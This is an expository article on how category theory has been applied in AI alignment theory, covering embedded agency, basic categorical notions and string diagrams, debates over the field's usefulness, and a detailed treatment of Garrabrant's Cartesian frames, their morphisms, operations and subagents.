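# Category theory in AI alignment theory: what it has contributed, what sceptics say, and whether to learn it

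## What category theory is, and what alignment researchers hoped it would do

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded it in the 1940s, and it is now used in most of pure mathematics and parts of physics and computer science. Applied category theory, a younger research field, uses the same tools to study systems outside pure mathematics, such as electrical circuits, databases and networks of random variables.

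AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Alignment theorists work on it with definitions and proofs, while most of their colleagues train and test models. Since about 2020, some of these theorists have used ideas from category theory. The *Category theory* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment theory first appears, lists more than two dozen posts from 2019 to 2026.

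### What alignment theory is trying to define

Alignment theorists worry mostly about AI systems more capable than any that exist, which nobody can test yet. They therefore need definitions of words such as "agent", "goal", "concept" and "abstraction" that hold whatever the system is made of. The search for these definitions is called agent foundations. In a reply to *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, an online thread by the pseudonymous Moby-Dick (2026), Jonty Male described agent foundations as an attempt to get the right definitions of things like "agents" and "concepts", and said it increasingly uses applied category theory.

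Economics and reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward) have a standard picture of an agent, which receives observations, sends out actions, and picks the actions that lead to the most reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this picture fails for any real agent by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, her brain is smaller than the world it has to model, and she is made of the same matter as everything else.

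Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not itself computable. If a world contains two AIXI agents, each is part of the other's environment, and, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, that environment is outside the class AIXI can consider.

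Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents like Emmy. They lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of parts like those of the environment. These features interact. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, making it unclear which actions count as the agent's own.

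The five-and-ten problem shows most clearly how quickly ordinary reasoning breaks down here. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. Then the probability that it takes the five is zero, and if it evaluates that option in the usual way, by conditioning on it, it has to divide zero by zero.

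A version that uses logic in place of probability does worse. The agent has its own source code and the code of its world, and it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x, and if it takes the ten it gets y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One such sentence, P, is "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an "if" with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem (1955), whenever one can prove that a proof of a sentence would imply the sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. So P has a proof, and given enough time, the agent finds it and takes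 the five.

Every step of that reasoning is logically valid. But the agent has no sound meaning for "what would happen if it did otherwise", because the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

An agent too small to store its world must also use simplified models, often moving between several at different levels of detail. It may go through what Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis, in which it finds that terms in its goal have no counterpart in its better model of the world. People who want to inspect an AI system's goals from outside face a similar difficulty. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes a research agenda that seeks a theory of how systems learn concepts and how one system's concepts translate into another's. One aim is to let researchers find the components in an AI that act like a goal and replace them with the users' values.

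These problems remain open. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning research still typically leaves out embeddedness, and proposes an agent simulated by the environment's own dynamics. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most obvious repair to AIXI, having it predict its own actions along with its observations. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this fails, but the paper obtained some positive results as well as negative ones.

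### Categories, functors and natural transformations

Leinster (2014), in *Basic Category Theory*, defines a category as a collection of objects and, for any two objects A and B, a collection of arrows from A to B, also called "morphisms" or "maps". If f runs from A to B and g runs from B to C, there is a composite arrow g ∘ f ("g after f") from A to C. Composition is associative, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f. Each object A has an identity arrow 1_A that changes nothing when composed with another arrow, so f ∘ 1_A = f = 1_B ∘ f. The definition requires nothing more, and it leaves open what the objects are and what the arrows do.

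In the most familiar example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. Composition means applying one function after another, and the identity on a set sends each element to itself.

A partial order gives a very different kind of category. For example, the objects can be the positive integers, with one arrow from a to b whenever a divides b. There is an arrow from 2 to 6 and one from 6 to 12, and their composite is the arrow from 2 to 12. Composition works because divisibility is transitive, and identities exist because every number divides itself. Associativity holds because there is never more than one arrow from one object to another. The arrow from 2 to 6 is just the fact that 2 divides 6, not a function.

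A diagram of objects and arrows commutes if all paths between the same two points have the same composite. For example, in a square with the integers at every corner, one path might double a number and then square it, while the other squares it and then multiplies by four. This square commutes because (2n)² = 4n². In a partial order every diagram commutes, because there is at most one arrow from one object to another. Scientists rely on commuting squares whenever they trust a simplified model, even if they don't use the term. Running the detailed model forward and then summarising the result should give the same answer as summarising first and then running the simplified model forward.

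A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identities and composites, so F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). Between two partial orders, a functor is an order-preserving map, as *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (2011) observes. For instance, sending each positive integer to itself is a functor from the positive integers ordered by divisibility to the positive integers ordered by size, because a ≤ b whenever a divides b.

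The third notion, natural transformation, compares two functors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Theory* (1996) gives a small example. One functor leaves every set and function unchanged. The other, the power set functor, sends a set X to the set of its subsets, and a function f from X to Y to the function that takes each subset of X to its image under f. For each set X, there is a map from X to its set of subsets that sends x to {x}. These maps form a natural transformation because a certain square commutes for every f. Applying f to x and then forming the one-element set gives {f(x)}, and so does forming {x} first and then taking its image under f.

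The condition rules out some recipes that look equally uniform, such as the one that sends every element x to the whole set X. Going one way round the square gives all of Y, while going the other way gives the image of X, which leaves out part of Y whenever f misses an element. The two results can therefore differ, so the family is not natural.

Category theory began with this notion. In the early 1940s, topologists were using the phrase "natural transformation" informally. To define it, Eilenberg and Mac Lane had to define functors, and for that they had to define categories. In their 1945 paper, they called the concept of a category "essentially an auxiliary one".

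### One definition, several products

Category theory typically defines an object by its relations to all other objects of its kind. For example, the product of two sets X and Y is usually defined as the set of pairs (x, y) with x in X and y in Y. The categorical definition uses only arrows, which for sets are functions, and doesn't mention elements. A product of X and Y is an object P with arrows p₁ from P to X and p₂ from P to Y, such that for any object A with arrows f₁ to X and f₂ to Y, there is exactly one arrow f from A to P with p₁ ∘ f = f₁ and p₂ ∘ f = f₂. Mathematicians call a condition of this form a universal property.

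For sets, the set of ordered pairs satisfies this definition. Let p₁ and p₂ pick out the first and second entries. Given f₁ and f₂, the function f(a) = (f₁(a), f₂(a)) satisfies the two equations, and it is the only function that does, because they fix both entries of f(a).

The same definition applies in a partial order, where an arrow from a to b means a ≤ b. The two arrows out of P make P a lower bound of X and Y, and the rest of the definition means that anything below both X and Y is also below P. So P is their greatest lower bound. For real numbers in their usual order, the product of two numbers is the smaller one. For subsets of a given set, ordered by inclusion, it is the intersection, and for positive integers ordered by divisibility, it is the greatest common divisor.

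A product is also unique, up to a reversible relabelling, and one proof covers all of these cases. Suppose P and Q are both products of X and Y. Since P is a product, there is exactly one arrow u from Q to P compatible with the arrows to X and Y. Likewise, since Q is a product, there is exactly one such arrow v from P to Q. The composite u ∘ v and the identity 1_P are both arrows from P to itself that are compatible with the arrows to X and Y. Only one such arrow exists, so u ∘ v = 1_P. The same argument with P and Q exchanged gives v ∘ u = 1_Q, so P and Q are isomorphic, which is the categorical version of "the same". For sets, this means that pairs can be built as either (x, y) or (y, x). For integers, it means that repeated division and prime factorisation must give the same greatest common divisor. After an argument of the same form about rings (number systems with addition and multiplication),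 Leinster remarks that the proof "has very little to do with rings".

A functor need not carry products to products. If positive whole numbers are ordered by divisibility, the product of 4 and 6 is their greatest common divisor, 2, but if they are ordered by size, it is the smaller number, 4. The functor from the first order to the second sends each number to itself, so it preserves every arrow but not this product. Whether a map respects the way parts join into wholes is therefore a separate question from whether it is a functor, and often the more interesting one. A theorem that answers it is called a compositionality theorem. It derives a property of the whole from properties of the parts and the way they are joined.

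The idea that relations determine an object also has an exact form, which follows from a theorem called the Yoneda lemma. Call the arrows from B to A the view of A from B. If two objects have matching views from every B, and the matching is natural in the sense above, then the objects are isomorphic. Under divisibility, this means that two positive integers with the same divisors are equal. The view from a single B may not be enough. In the category of groups (sets with an invertible, associative multiplication), the view of a group from the integers gives its set of elements but not how they multiply.

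### Pictures with exact rules

Much of applied category theory is done with string diagrams, which look more like flow charts than algebra. Each box is a process, and each wire is a type of thing that a process consumes or produces. Joining an output wire to an input wire means doing one process after the other, and placing boxes side by side means doing them independently. These diagrams describe symmetric monoidal categories, which have a second operation besides composition, for placing objects and arrows in parallel.

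Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, show what the notation is good for with two diagrams. In the first, a wire x splits in two, each branch passes through its own box g, and both results go into a box f along with another wire, y. In the second, x passes through a single box g before the wire splits, so f receives two copies of one result. Ordinary notation writes both as f(g(x), g(x), y). The diagrams distinguish them, which is useful if g takes a lot of computation and even more useful if g is random. If g tosses a coin, the first diagram has two independent tosses, while the second has a single toss whose result f receives twice.

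String diagrams are formal objects with rules for when two of them are equal. André Joyal and Ross Street proved that continuously deforming a diagram, within certain limits, does not change the arrow it stands for. This theorem, which *Normalization for planar string diagrams and a quadratic equivalence algorithm* (2018) restates, justifies reasoning with the diagrams. It also means that some algebraic laws don't have to be written down. One is the interchange law, (h ⊗ i) ∘ (f ⊗ g) = (h ∘ f) ⊗ (i ∘ g), where ⊗ means "in parallel". If f and then h happen on one track while g and then i happen on another, reading the diagram stage by stage gives the same result as reading it track by track. Both sides of the equation are the same drawing, as *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains.

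### The hope

These tools are appealing for the problems of embedded agency. If no physical boundary separates an agent from its world, a mathematics that identifies things by their relations may work better than one that needs the boundary in advance. To describe an agent made of the same parts as its world, we need a theory of how parts combine into wholes. Translating between models at different levels of detail is at least the kind of job that functors and natural transformations do.

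Category theorists and safety researchers met in May 2021 with hopes of this sort. The organisers' page, Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), describes applied category theory's tools for "creating and layering flexible abstractions" and the need many in AI safety felt for better abstractions about intelligence, agency and optimisation. Hirsh wrote in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that the meaning of agency, intelligence and control had "not yet been abstracted well mathematically", and that category theory seemed well suited to doing so because it "emphasizes context over content".

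This draws on an older ambition to prove single theorems that apply in many fields. *Physics, Topology, Logic and Computation* (Baez and Stay, 2009) matches terms across disciplines. The category theorist's "object" and "morphism" can be read as "system" and "process" in physics, "proposition" and "proof" in logic, and "data type" and "program" in programming. The paper makes parts of the analogy exact by showing that the four fields in its title use closely related kinds of category. This appeals to alignment researchers because a theorem about everything that satisfies a universal property also covers any future system that satisfies it.

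That last step is the weak point. A future AI system is covered only if it satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and somebody has to show that the actual system does. The short proof that products are unique doesn't show whether a given thing is a product. Likewise, a good definition of "agent" would leave open how to recognise one in a trained network.

### Four uses, and a test for each

Arguments about category theory's value in alignment often switch between different senses in which it could help. In October 2025 a master's student, relaying a question from a professor of category theory, asked for examples in an online thread, Pierre R (2025), *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*. The professor wanted to know whether people in AI use category theory just as a language, or whether it has led to non-trivial results that would have been impossible or much harder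 to reach without it. The mathematician John Baez replied that applied category theory is often useful less for its theorems than for software. Category theory might therefore help in four ways, by providing a language, by making new results possible or easier to reach, by supporting software and, as Baez and Stay hoped, by carrying ideas between fields.

| Use | What category theory supplies | Test |
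| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Vocabulary and definitions | Restate the idea in ordinary terms. Does it become longer or vaguer, or reopen a choice that the categorical version had settled? |
| Transfer | A theorem that holds in several fields | Can someone name the theorem, and a consequence that people in the receiving field did not already have? |
| Proof | Machinery for reaching a new result | Would the result be hard to state or to prove without categories? |
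| Software | A design for programs | Does a working program gain something from the design, such as reuse or a checkable guarantee? |

Greatest common divisors are a poor example of transferring results between fields. The general proof that products are unique applies to them, but number theorists already knew they were unique. The definition of a product works well as shared language, because it replaces a family of separate constructions and specifies what they have in common.

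The test for proof needs the most care, because it is easy to mistake a formalism that forms a category for a result that needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that almost every known kind of mathematical structure yields a category once one adds the appropriate maps. To show that a new model of agents forms a category, an author has to pick the arrows and check associativity and identities, which often takes an afternoon and establishes very little by itself. What can be proved depends on which arrows the author chooses. If the objects are sets and the only arrows are one-to-one functions, the result is still a category, but a one-element set and a two-element set no longer have a product. (Any candidate P would need a one-to-one map into the one-element set, so it could have at most one element, and its map into the two-element set could reach only one member.)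 The useful questions are why a formalism has these arrows and not others, and what follows from them that was not already visible in the underlying sets and functions.

Van Kampen's theorem, a famous compositionality theorem, is a borderline case. Under favourable conditions it gives the fundamental group of a space, an algebraic record of the loops in it, from the fundamental groups of two overlapping pieces and of their overlap. In categorical terms it can be stated in one line: the functor that sends spaces to groups carries this way of joining pieces to the corresponding way of joining groups. Van Kampen worked in the 1930s, before categories existed, and according to Leinster he had to state the theorem in a much more complicated way. Categories made it easier to state and reuse, but they weren't needed to discover it.

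Ryan Wisnesky, who runs a company built on categorical databases, raised roughly this objection to the professor's question. He argued that category theory applies to any system made by composition, as group theory applies to anything symmetric, and that the answer to whether one must use it is often "no", simply because people are clever. Taken strictly, the objection would make the test useless, since hardly any branch of mathematics is indispensable in that sense. The sensible way to apply the test is to find the shortest argument that avoids categories and ask how much worse it is.

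James Deikun argued in the same thread that hardly any theoretical results of any sort apply to the AI that people actually use, so the lack of important ones that depend on category theory is weak evidence about whether it could be essential to such results. This is fair, but it also means that enthusiasts lack the best evidence they could offer. Of those who replied, Morgan Rogers came closest to giving an example, by pointing to talks at that year's applied category theory conference.

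Outside alignment, category theory has its firmest record in software. The ZX-calculus, a language of string diagrams that generalises quantum circuits, underlies state-of-the-art algorithms for optimising those circuits, and Piedeleu and Zanasi report that quantum computing companies have widely adopted it. Most of the safety funding for category theory has also gone to software. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists the categorical projects that draw on the UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Baez guesses that the reasoning behind the programme is that software based on general abstract mathematics is "more flexible, yet also easier to formally verify".

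*Meets in Preorders*, an AlgebraicJulia tutorial for the applied category theory library Catlab, shows a benefit and a drawback of using category theory in programming. Its code computes greatest lower bounds from the definition, by collecting everything below each of two elements and looking for the largest element in the overlap. On a five-element example, it correctly reports that one pair has no greatest lower bound. A programmer could have written this search as ordinary graph code without knowing any category theory, so here the universal property contributes a specification to test the code against. A program that follows the definition literally is slow because it repeats the same search for every comparison, and the tutorial warns that programmers who need speed end up breaking down their clean abstractions.

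## Cartesian frames: agency as a choice of boundary

Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's essay, has no controller and no fixed boundary between herself and her world. In October 2020 Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to describe agents like her without first finding the one correct boundary. Each choice of boundary gives a separate mathematical object, called a Cartesian frame, and the theory is about how these frames relate. For example, the agent in a football match could be a whole team in one frame and a single player in another, with the teammates counted as part of the environment.

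In the slides for the talk *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) traces the idea to Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with its environment, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. Pearl starts from a static object, a probability distribution over many variables, and uses its structure to work out which variables cause which. Garrabrant wanted to do something similar with the payoff tables of game theory, so that inputs, outputs and time would be derived from the theory rather than assumed at the start.

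### The definition, with an umbrella

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function from A × E to W. The world a · e results if the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e. If A and E are finite, one can draw the frame as a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and worlds as entries. An option may be a single act or a policy for a whole lifetime.

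In Garrabrant's example, the agent carries an umbrella (u) or doesn't (n), and the weather is rain (r) or sun (s).

| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| umbrella | ur | us |
| none | nr | ns |

An event is a set S of worlds. "The agent has an umbrella" is the event {ur, us}. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. If it can do both, it controls S. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the top row lies inside {ur, us} and the bottom row lies outside it. It doesn't control whether it rains, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

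In a Cartesian frame, an agent controls every event that it can choose either to ensure or to prevent. This definition of control replaces the usual notion of an output, so nobody has to decide whether the agent's real output is the motion of its hand or the words it types.

The replacement for an input is less obvious because the frame has no sensors. Garrabrant treats observing something as being able to make one's choice depend on it. The agent can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that means "if S, do a₀, otherwise do a₁". More exactly, for every e, if a · e is in S then a · e = a₀ · e, and if a · e is outside S then a · e = a₁ · e.

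In the frame above, the agent can't observe rain, because no row has an umbrella in the rain and none in the sun. Two conditional policies change that:

| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| umbrella | ur | us |
| none | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

The four rows now cover every combination, so for any two rows, some row matches the first in the rain column and the second in the sun column. This makes rain observable. Both new rows are needed, because if only the third row were added, the agent could not follow the policy "if rain, none, otherwise umbrella". Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that this makes observation all or nothing, since one missing conditional policy is enough to make an event unobservable.

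### Nothing is both controlled and observed

The first real theorem is that if the environment has at least one option, no event is both controllable and observable.

Suppose a set of worlds S were both observable and controllable. Since the agent can ensure S, it has an option a₁ that lands in S whatever the environment does. Since it can prevent S, it has an option a₀ that always lands outside S. Since it can observe S, it has an option a that acts like a₀ if S holds and like a₁ otherwise. For any environment option e, if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then a · e = a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so no such S exists.

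The environment can't be empty because the proof has to pick an e from it. If the environment is empty, each row has no entries, so it vacuously lies both inside and outside every event, and an agent with at least one option controls and observes everything. The theorem doesn't also require the agent to have options, because an agent without options can't ensure anything.

The argument needs only one column that contains both a world in S and a world outside it. So if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, and the environment alone determines whether S happens. The converse is false, because in the first umbrella frame the environment alone determines the weather, but the agent can't observe it.

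Shah compares the contradiction to "this sentence is false". It is also relevant to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent goes wrong by conditioning on its own action. In a frame, an agent with a real choice about an event can never condition on that event. But this follows from assuming free choice, and frames don't explain how an agent that can read its own source code should think about the options it won't take.

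The definitions also have some odd consequences. An agent with a single option observes every event, because "if S, do a, otherwise do a" is always available. If an agent can pick any of the four umbrella worlds directly and its environment has only one option, the agent controls every event except the certain and the impossible ones, which are the only events it observes. Giving an agent more options never reduces the set of events it controls, but it can reduce the set it observes.

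Garrabrant's third example adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every entry in that column is the same world m. The agent now controls nothing, since it can't prevent any event that contains m or ensure any event that doesn't. It can still ensure "umbrella or meteor". To restore its control, one has to delete the meteor column, an operation Garrabrant calls assuming.

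### Maps between frames

Everything so far is about rows and columns of tables. Category theory comes in with the arrows. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. One, g, sends each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent. The other, h, sends each option of D's environment back to an option of C's environment. For every a in A and f in F they must satisfy

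a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

Garrabrant's 2020 post *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* treats a morphism as an interface through which C's agent can play D's game. C's agent picks a, which D's environment receives as g(a), and D's environment picks f, which C's agent receives as h(f). The morphism's equation guarantees that both end up in the same world.

There is a morphism from the first umbrella frame to the second that sends "umbrella" and "none" to the options of the same name and leaves the weather unchanged. There is no morphism in the other direction. Such a morphism would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun, because every world records the weather. It would then have to send "umbrella only if it rains", whose row is ur, ns, to an option in the first frame with the same row, and the first frame has no such option.

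If there is a morphism from C to D, and option a ensures S in C, then g(a) ensures S in D, because g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which is in S. Garrabrant therefore takes a morphism from C to D to mean that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. An agent can be stronger by having more options or by facing fewer possible environments. A student deciding whether to study for a test was stronger yesterday, before she ruled out cheating, because she had an extra option (a row). She would also be stronger if she learned that her teacher was a harsh marker, because that would rule out an environment (a column). Neither of these two stronger frames has a morphism to the other. Some pairs of frames have morphisms both ways without being equivalent, because one agent has more options and the other faces fewer environments. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for telling whether a morphism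 exists, and conjectures that the problem might be NP-complete.

Frames over W and their morphisms form a category, Chu(W). An isomorphism in this category requires both g and h to be one-to-one and onto, which is too strict for decisions because an agent has no reason to tell apart two rows with the same entries. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, therefore calls two frames biextensionally equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them isomorphic. Nearly all the later definitions ignore differences of this kind.

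### Coarser worlds

Duplicates mostly appear when somebody describes the world in less detail. Suppose we record only whether the agent gets wet, so that nr becomes "wet" and the other three worlds become "dry". The first umbrella frame then has the rows (dry, dry) and (wet, dry), and the second has the same two rows, each twice. Deleting the duplicates makes the frames identical, so at this level of description it makes no difference whether the agent can see the weather.

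Any function p from W to a coarser set of worlds V gives a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V), which applies p to every entry. The functor preserves morphisms because the equation that defines a morphism stays true when p is applied to both sides. The frames of Garrabrant and colleagues can therefore be moved to a coarser description and keep their comparisons of strength, though what an agent can observe may change.

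One early reader objected that W can't be the microscopic world. The microscopic laws of physics don't merge different states into one, so every pair of options would lead to a different world, and the world would be no more than a record of the two choices. The objection can be made stronger. If different pairs always lead to different worlds, then a · e = a₀ · e forces a = a₀, and an agent with two or more options can observe only events that are certain or impossible. In the second umbrella frame, the agent observes rain only because the worlds leave out which policy it followed. If they recorded the policy too, rain would be unobservable again. So whether an agent observes rain depends partly on how much detail the modeller left out. That fits Garrabrant's view of frames as one description among many, but it is awkward for anyone who hoped to discover from the physics alone what an AI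 system observes.

### Combining agents

Three operations build new frames from old ones. The sum C ⊕ D describes an agent that can choose which of two games to play. It has all the options of C's agent and of D's agent. Each environment option is a pair (e, f), because the environment needs a response for either game. Garrabrant's example is Rebecca, who can think about her next chess move or put her plate on the board and have lunch.

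In the product C & D, the environment instead determines which game is played, and the agent chooses a pair (a, b), with one plan for each game. If one frame contains only the rain column and another only the sun column, their product is the second umbrella frame.

*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the theory, defines observation categorically. An event S is observable in C if and only if C is biextensionally equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where every world in C₀ lies in S and every world in C₁ lies outside it. This is the product from the previous section, with the same universal property. An equally short definition in ordinary language is that the agent can choose separately what to do if S holds and what to do if it doesn't. The categorical version connects observation to a standard construction but adds little else to the definition.

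The third operation, the tensor C ⊗ D, describes two agents acting as a team. The team's options are pairs (a, b). Its environment is harder to define, because each agent is part of the other's environment but neither should be part of the team's. Garrabrant defines an environment option for the team as a pair of functions (g, h). The function g gives the environment that the second agent faces for each choice a by the first, and h gives the environment that the first agent faces for each choice b by the second. Both must lead to the same outcome, so a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for all a and b. These pairs of functions are the morphisms from C to D*, where D* is D with agent and environment swapped.

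*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, another of Garrabrant's 2020 posts, works through an example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. A world records who voted in favour, so there are eight worlds. Jack's frame has two rows for his own vote and four columns for the votes of the other two, and Kate's has the same shape. There are 16 functions from Jack's options to Kate's environments and 16 from Kate's options to Jack's environments. Of the 256 possible pairs, only two satisfy the equation, one in which Luke votes for the party and one in which he votes against. The construction therefore isolates Luke's vote, which is the actual environment of the team formed by Jack and Kate, although each of their frames combined his vote with the other teammate's.

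It works because the worlds contain enough detail. Suppose they record only whether the party happens, which a majority decides. Forming the team first and then coarsening its frame gives one column for each of Luke's votes, but coarsening Jack's and Kate's frames first and then forming the team gives six columns. One of the six is an environment in which there is no party whatever Jack and Kate do, although under majority rule they can always force one. The tensor includes this environment because it includes every environment compatible with both coarse frames, and those frames also fit a voting system in which a coin toss may turn one voter into a dictator.

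Coarsening preserves sums and products, but not tensors. Two frames don't determine the frame of the team, so a compositionality theorem for teams needs extra information about how the members fit together. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* introduces variants of sums and tensors that can remove spurious environments.

### Subagents

Standard game theory makes it awkward to describe a player who is part of another player. Garrabrant wanted one notion to cover two relations that look different: a footballer is part of a team, and a person who has made a promise has fewer options than before.

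The categorical definition of a subagent uses a special frame, ⊥, in which the agent's options are the worlds and the environment has only one option, so the agent picks the world. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

A morphism from C to ⊥ has a backward function that picks out one element e of C's environment. The equation for morphisms then forces the forward function to be a ↦ a · e, so these morphisms correspond one-to-one with C's environment options. If the morphism for e factors through D, it is the composite of a morphism (g, h) from C to D and the morphism from D to ⊥ for some f in D's environment, and composing the backward functions gives h(f) = e. The definition of a subagent therefore requires that for every e in C's environment there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D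 and an f in D's environment with h(f) = e. In other words, every situation that C's agent might face is one it could face while acting through D's agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the covering definition, and adopt it because it is easier to use in proofs.

Shah illustrates this with a team. Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds differ only in whether anybody pressed it. The team has two options, "press" and "don't press", and its environment has one. Alice's frame has two rows for her own choice and two columns for Bob's. The morphism that sends both of Alice's options to the team option "press" covers the column "Bob presses". The morphism that sends each of her options to the matching team option covers "Bob doesn't". Alice is therefore a subagent of the team, and showing this takes two morphisms, one for each of Bob's choices.

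A commitment needs only one morphism. The morphism described earlier makes the agent of the first umbrella frame a subagent of the agent of the second. Garrabrant calls subagents of this kind additive and those like Alice multiplicative. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* explains that additive subagents have fewer options, while multiplicative ones have less refined options.

Under a third definition, which generalizes the team picture, C is a subagent of D if C's agent is playing a game whose outcomes are the options of D's agent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the three definitions are equivalent and derive a decomposition theorem from the third. C is a subagent of D if and only if some frame between them is an additive subagent of D and has C as a multiplicative subagent. The proof first deletes every option of D's agent that the game can never produce, which is a commitment.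 The game can produce every remaining option, so C's agent is now an ordinary member of a team.

Two different frames can each be a subagent of the other, so the relation doesn't strictly rank parts and wholes. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the choice to Bob. She is a subagent of the pair, Alice and Bob. If she commits to never leaving the choice to Bob, the result is an agent that picks cake or pie, which is equivalent to the pair. So the pair is also a subagent of Alice, although the two frames aren't equivalent.

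The categorical definition makes it easy to see that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, because factoring through one frame and then another is still factoring. The covering definition gives the same result just as quickly, because some element of the middle frame's environment covers e, some element of the largest frame's environment covers that element, and the two coverings compose. By the previous section's test for proof, the categorical version isn't needed. Garrabrant argued for it partly because such a simple definition includes both commitments and teams, which is some evidence that they belong together.

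One commenter with long experience of category theory noted that the field already has a standard notion of a part, called a subobject, and that Garrabrant's is different and apparently weaker. The button example shows why the standard notion wouldn't be enough, since it covers commitments but not teammates. For Alice's frame to be a subobject of the team's, a single function would have to send the team's one environment option onto both of hers, which is impossible.

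Subagents also add a notion of time to Cartesian frames. One can partition an agent's options into blocks, let the environment choose the block, and leave the agent to choose within each block. Garrabrant calls this externalising. Suppose Alice plays White in a game of chess against Bob, and her options are policies for the whole game. Bob's first move isn't observable in her frame, because her own first move can't depend on it. Externalising her first move makes Bob's reply observable to the resulting subagent. Repeating this for each of her moves gives a sequence of subagents that control less and observe more as the game goes on.

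### What was already there

Mathematically, Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which category theorists had already studied for decades. Michael Barr's 1979 book treats the type of category they form. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes that post and the next as mostly "standard facts about Chu spaces". The sum, the product, the tensor and the swapping of agent and environment were all standard. Much of the notation comes from linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof can't freely copy or discard. Chu spaces provide a semantics for linear logic.

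The interpretation was new, as were the questions it raised about what an agent can control and observe, which agents are parts of others, and how the answers change when the description gets coarser. The control and observation theorem is part of this new work, and its proof uses no morphisms.

Cartesian frames did borrow from an existing field, but what they took was mainly a good definition, which is not quite the kind of transfer enthusiasts usually describe. Garrabrant proved by hand, in a page of checking, that the tensor is associative instead of citing the result, and he put the lack of links to the wider theory down to limited time and limited familiarity with category theory. Someone starting from payoff tables could have found the tensor's environment, which consists of pairs of functions that agree on the outcome, but Chu spaces supplied it along with a reason to expect it to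 behave well.

### Reception and later use

The 2021 paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presents part of the theory to decision theorists. Its main theorem is the decomposition of subagents. It also suggests several applications but doesn't carry them through. One is Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which asks what guarantees that the best act in a simplified decision problem is still the best in a more detailed one. Another is whether rational individuals can make up an irrational group, since frames can represent a group as having its own options. Frames might also be applied to models of how language evolved, in which simple agents combine into more sophisticated ones. Most of the category theory is in an appendix, because matrices are more familiar to decision theorists, and the paper lists a purely categorical version as future work that might streamline the proofs.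 It also leaves open how to add probabilities over environments, without which a frame can't express that an agent maximises expected utility.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has a rival formalism, generalised models, that includes probabilities. A generalised model represents a situation by a set of features, a set of worlds described by those features, and a probability distribution over the worlds. Generalised models also form a category, and in February 2021 Armstrong posted an explanation of how to treat Cartesian frames as generalised models.

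Another reader tried to check the theory in HOL, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic, where the objects of a category have to form a set. This caused a problem because an agent can be any set of options, so any collection of frames could be the agent of a further frame. There would then be at least as many frames as collections of frames, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. The reader proposed allowing only finite frames, and Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, though a later theory with randomised strategies might need infinite ones. This is a modest example of the software use, since checking the theory by machine required a decision that the informal version had left open.

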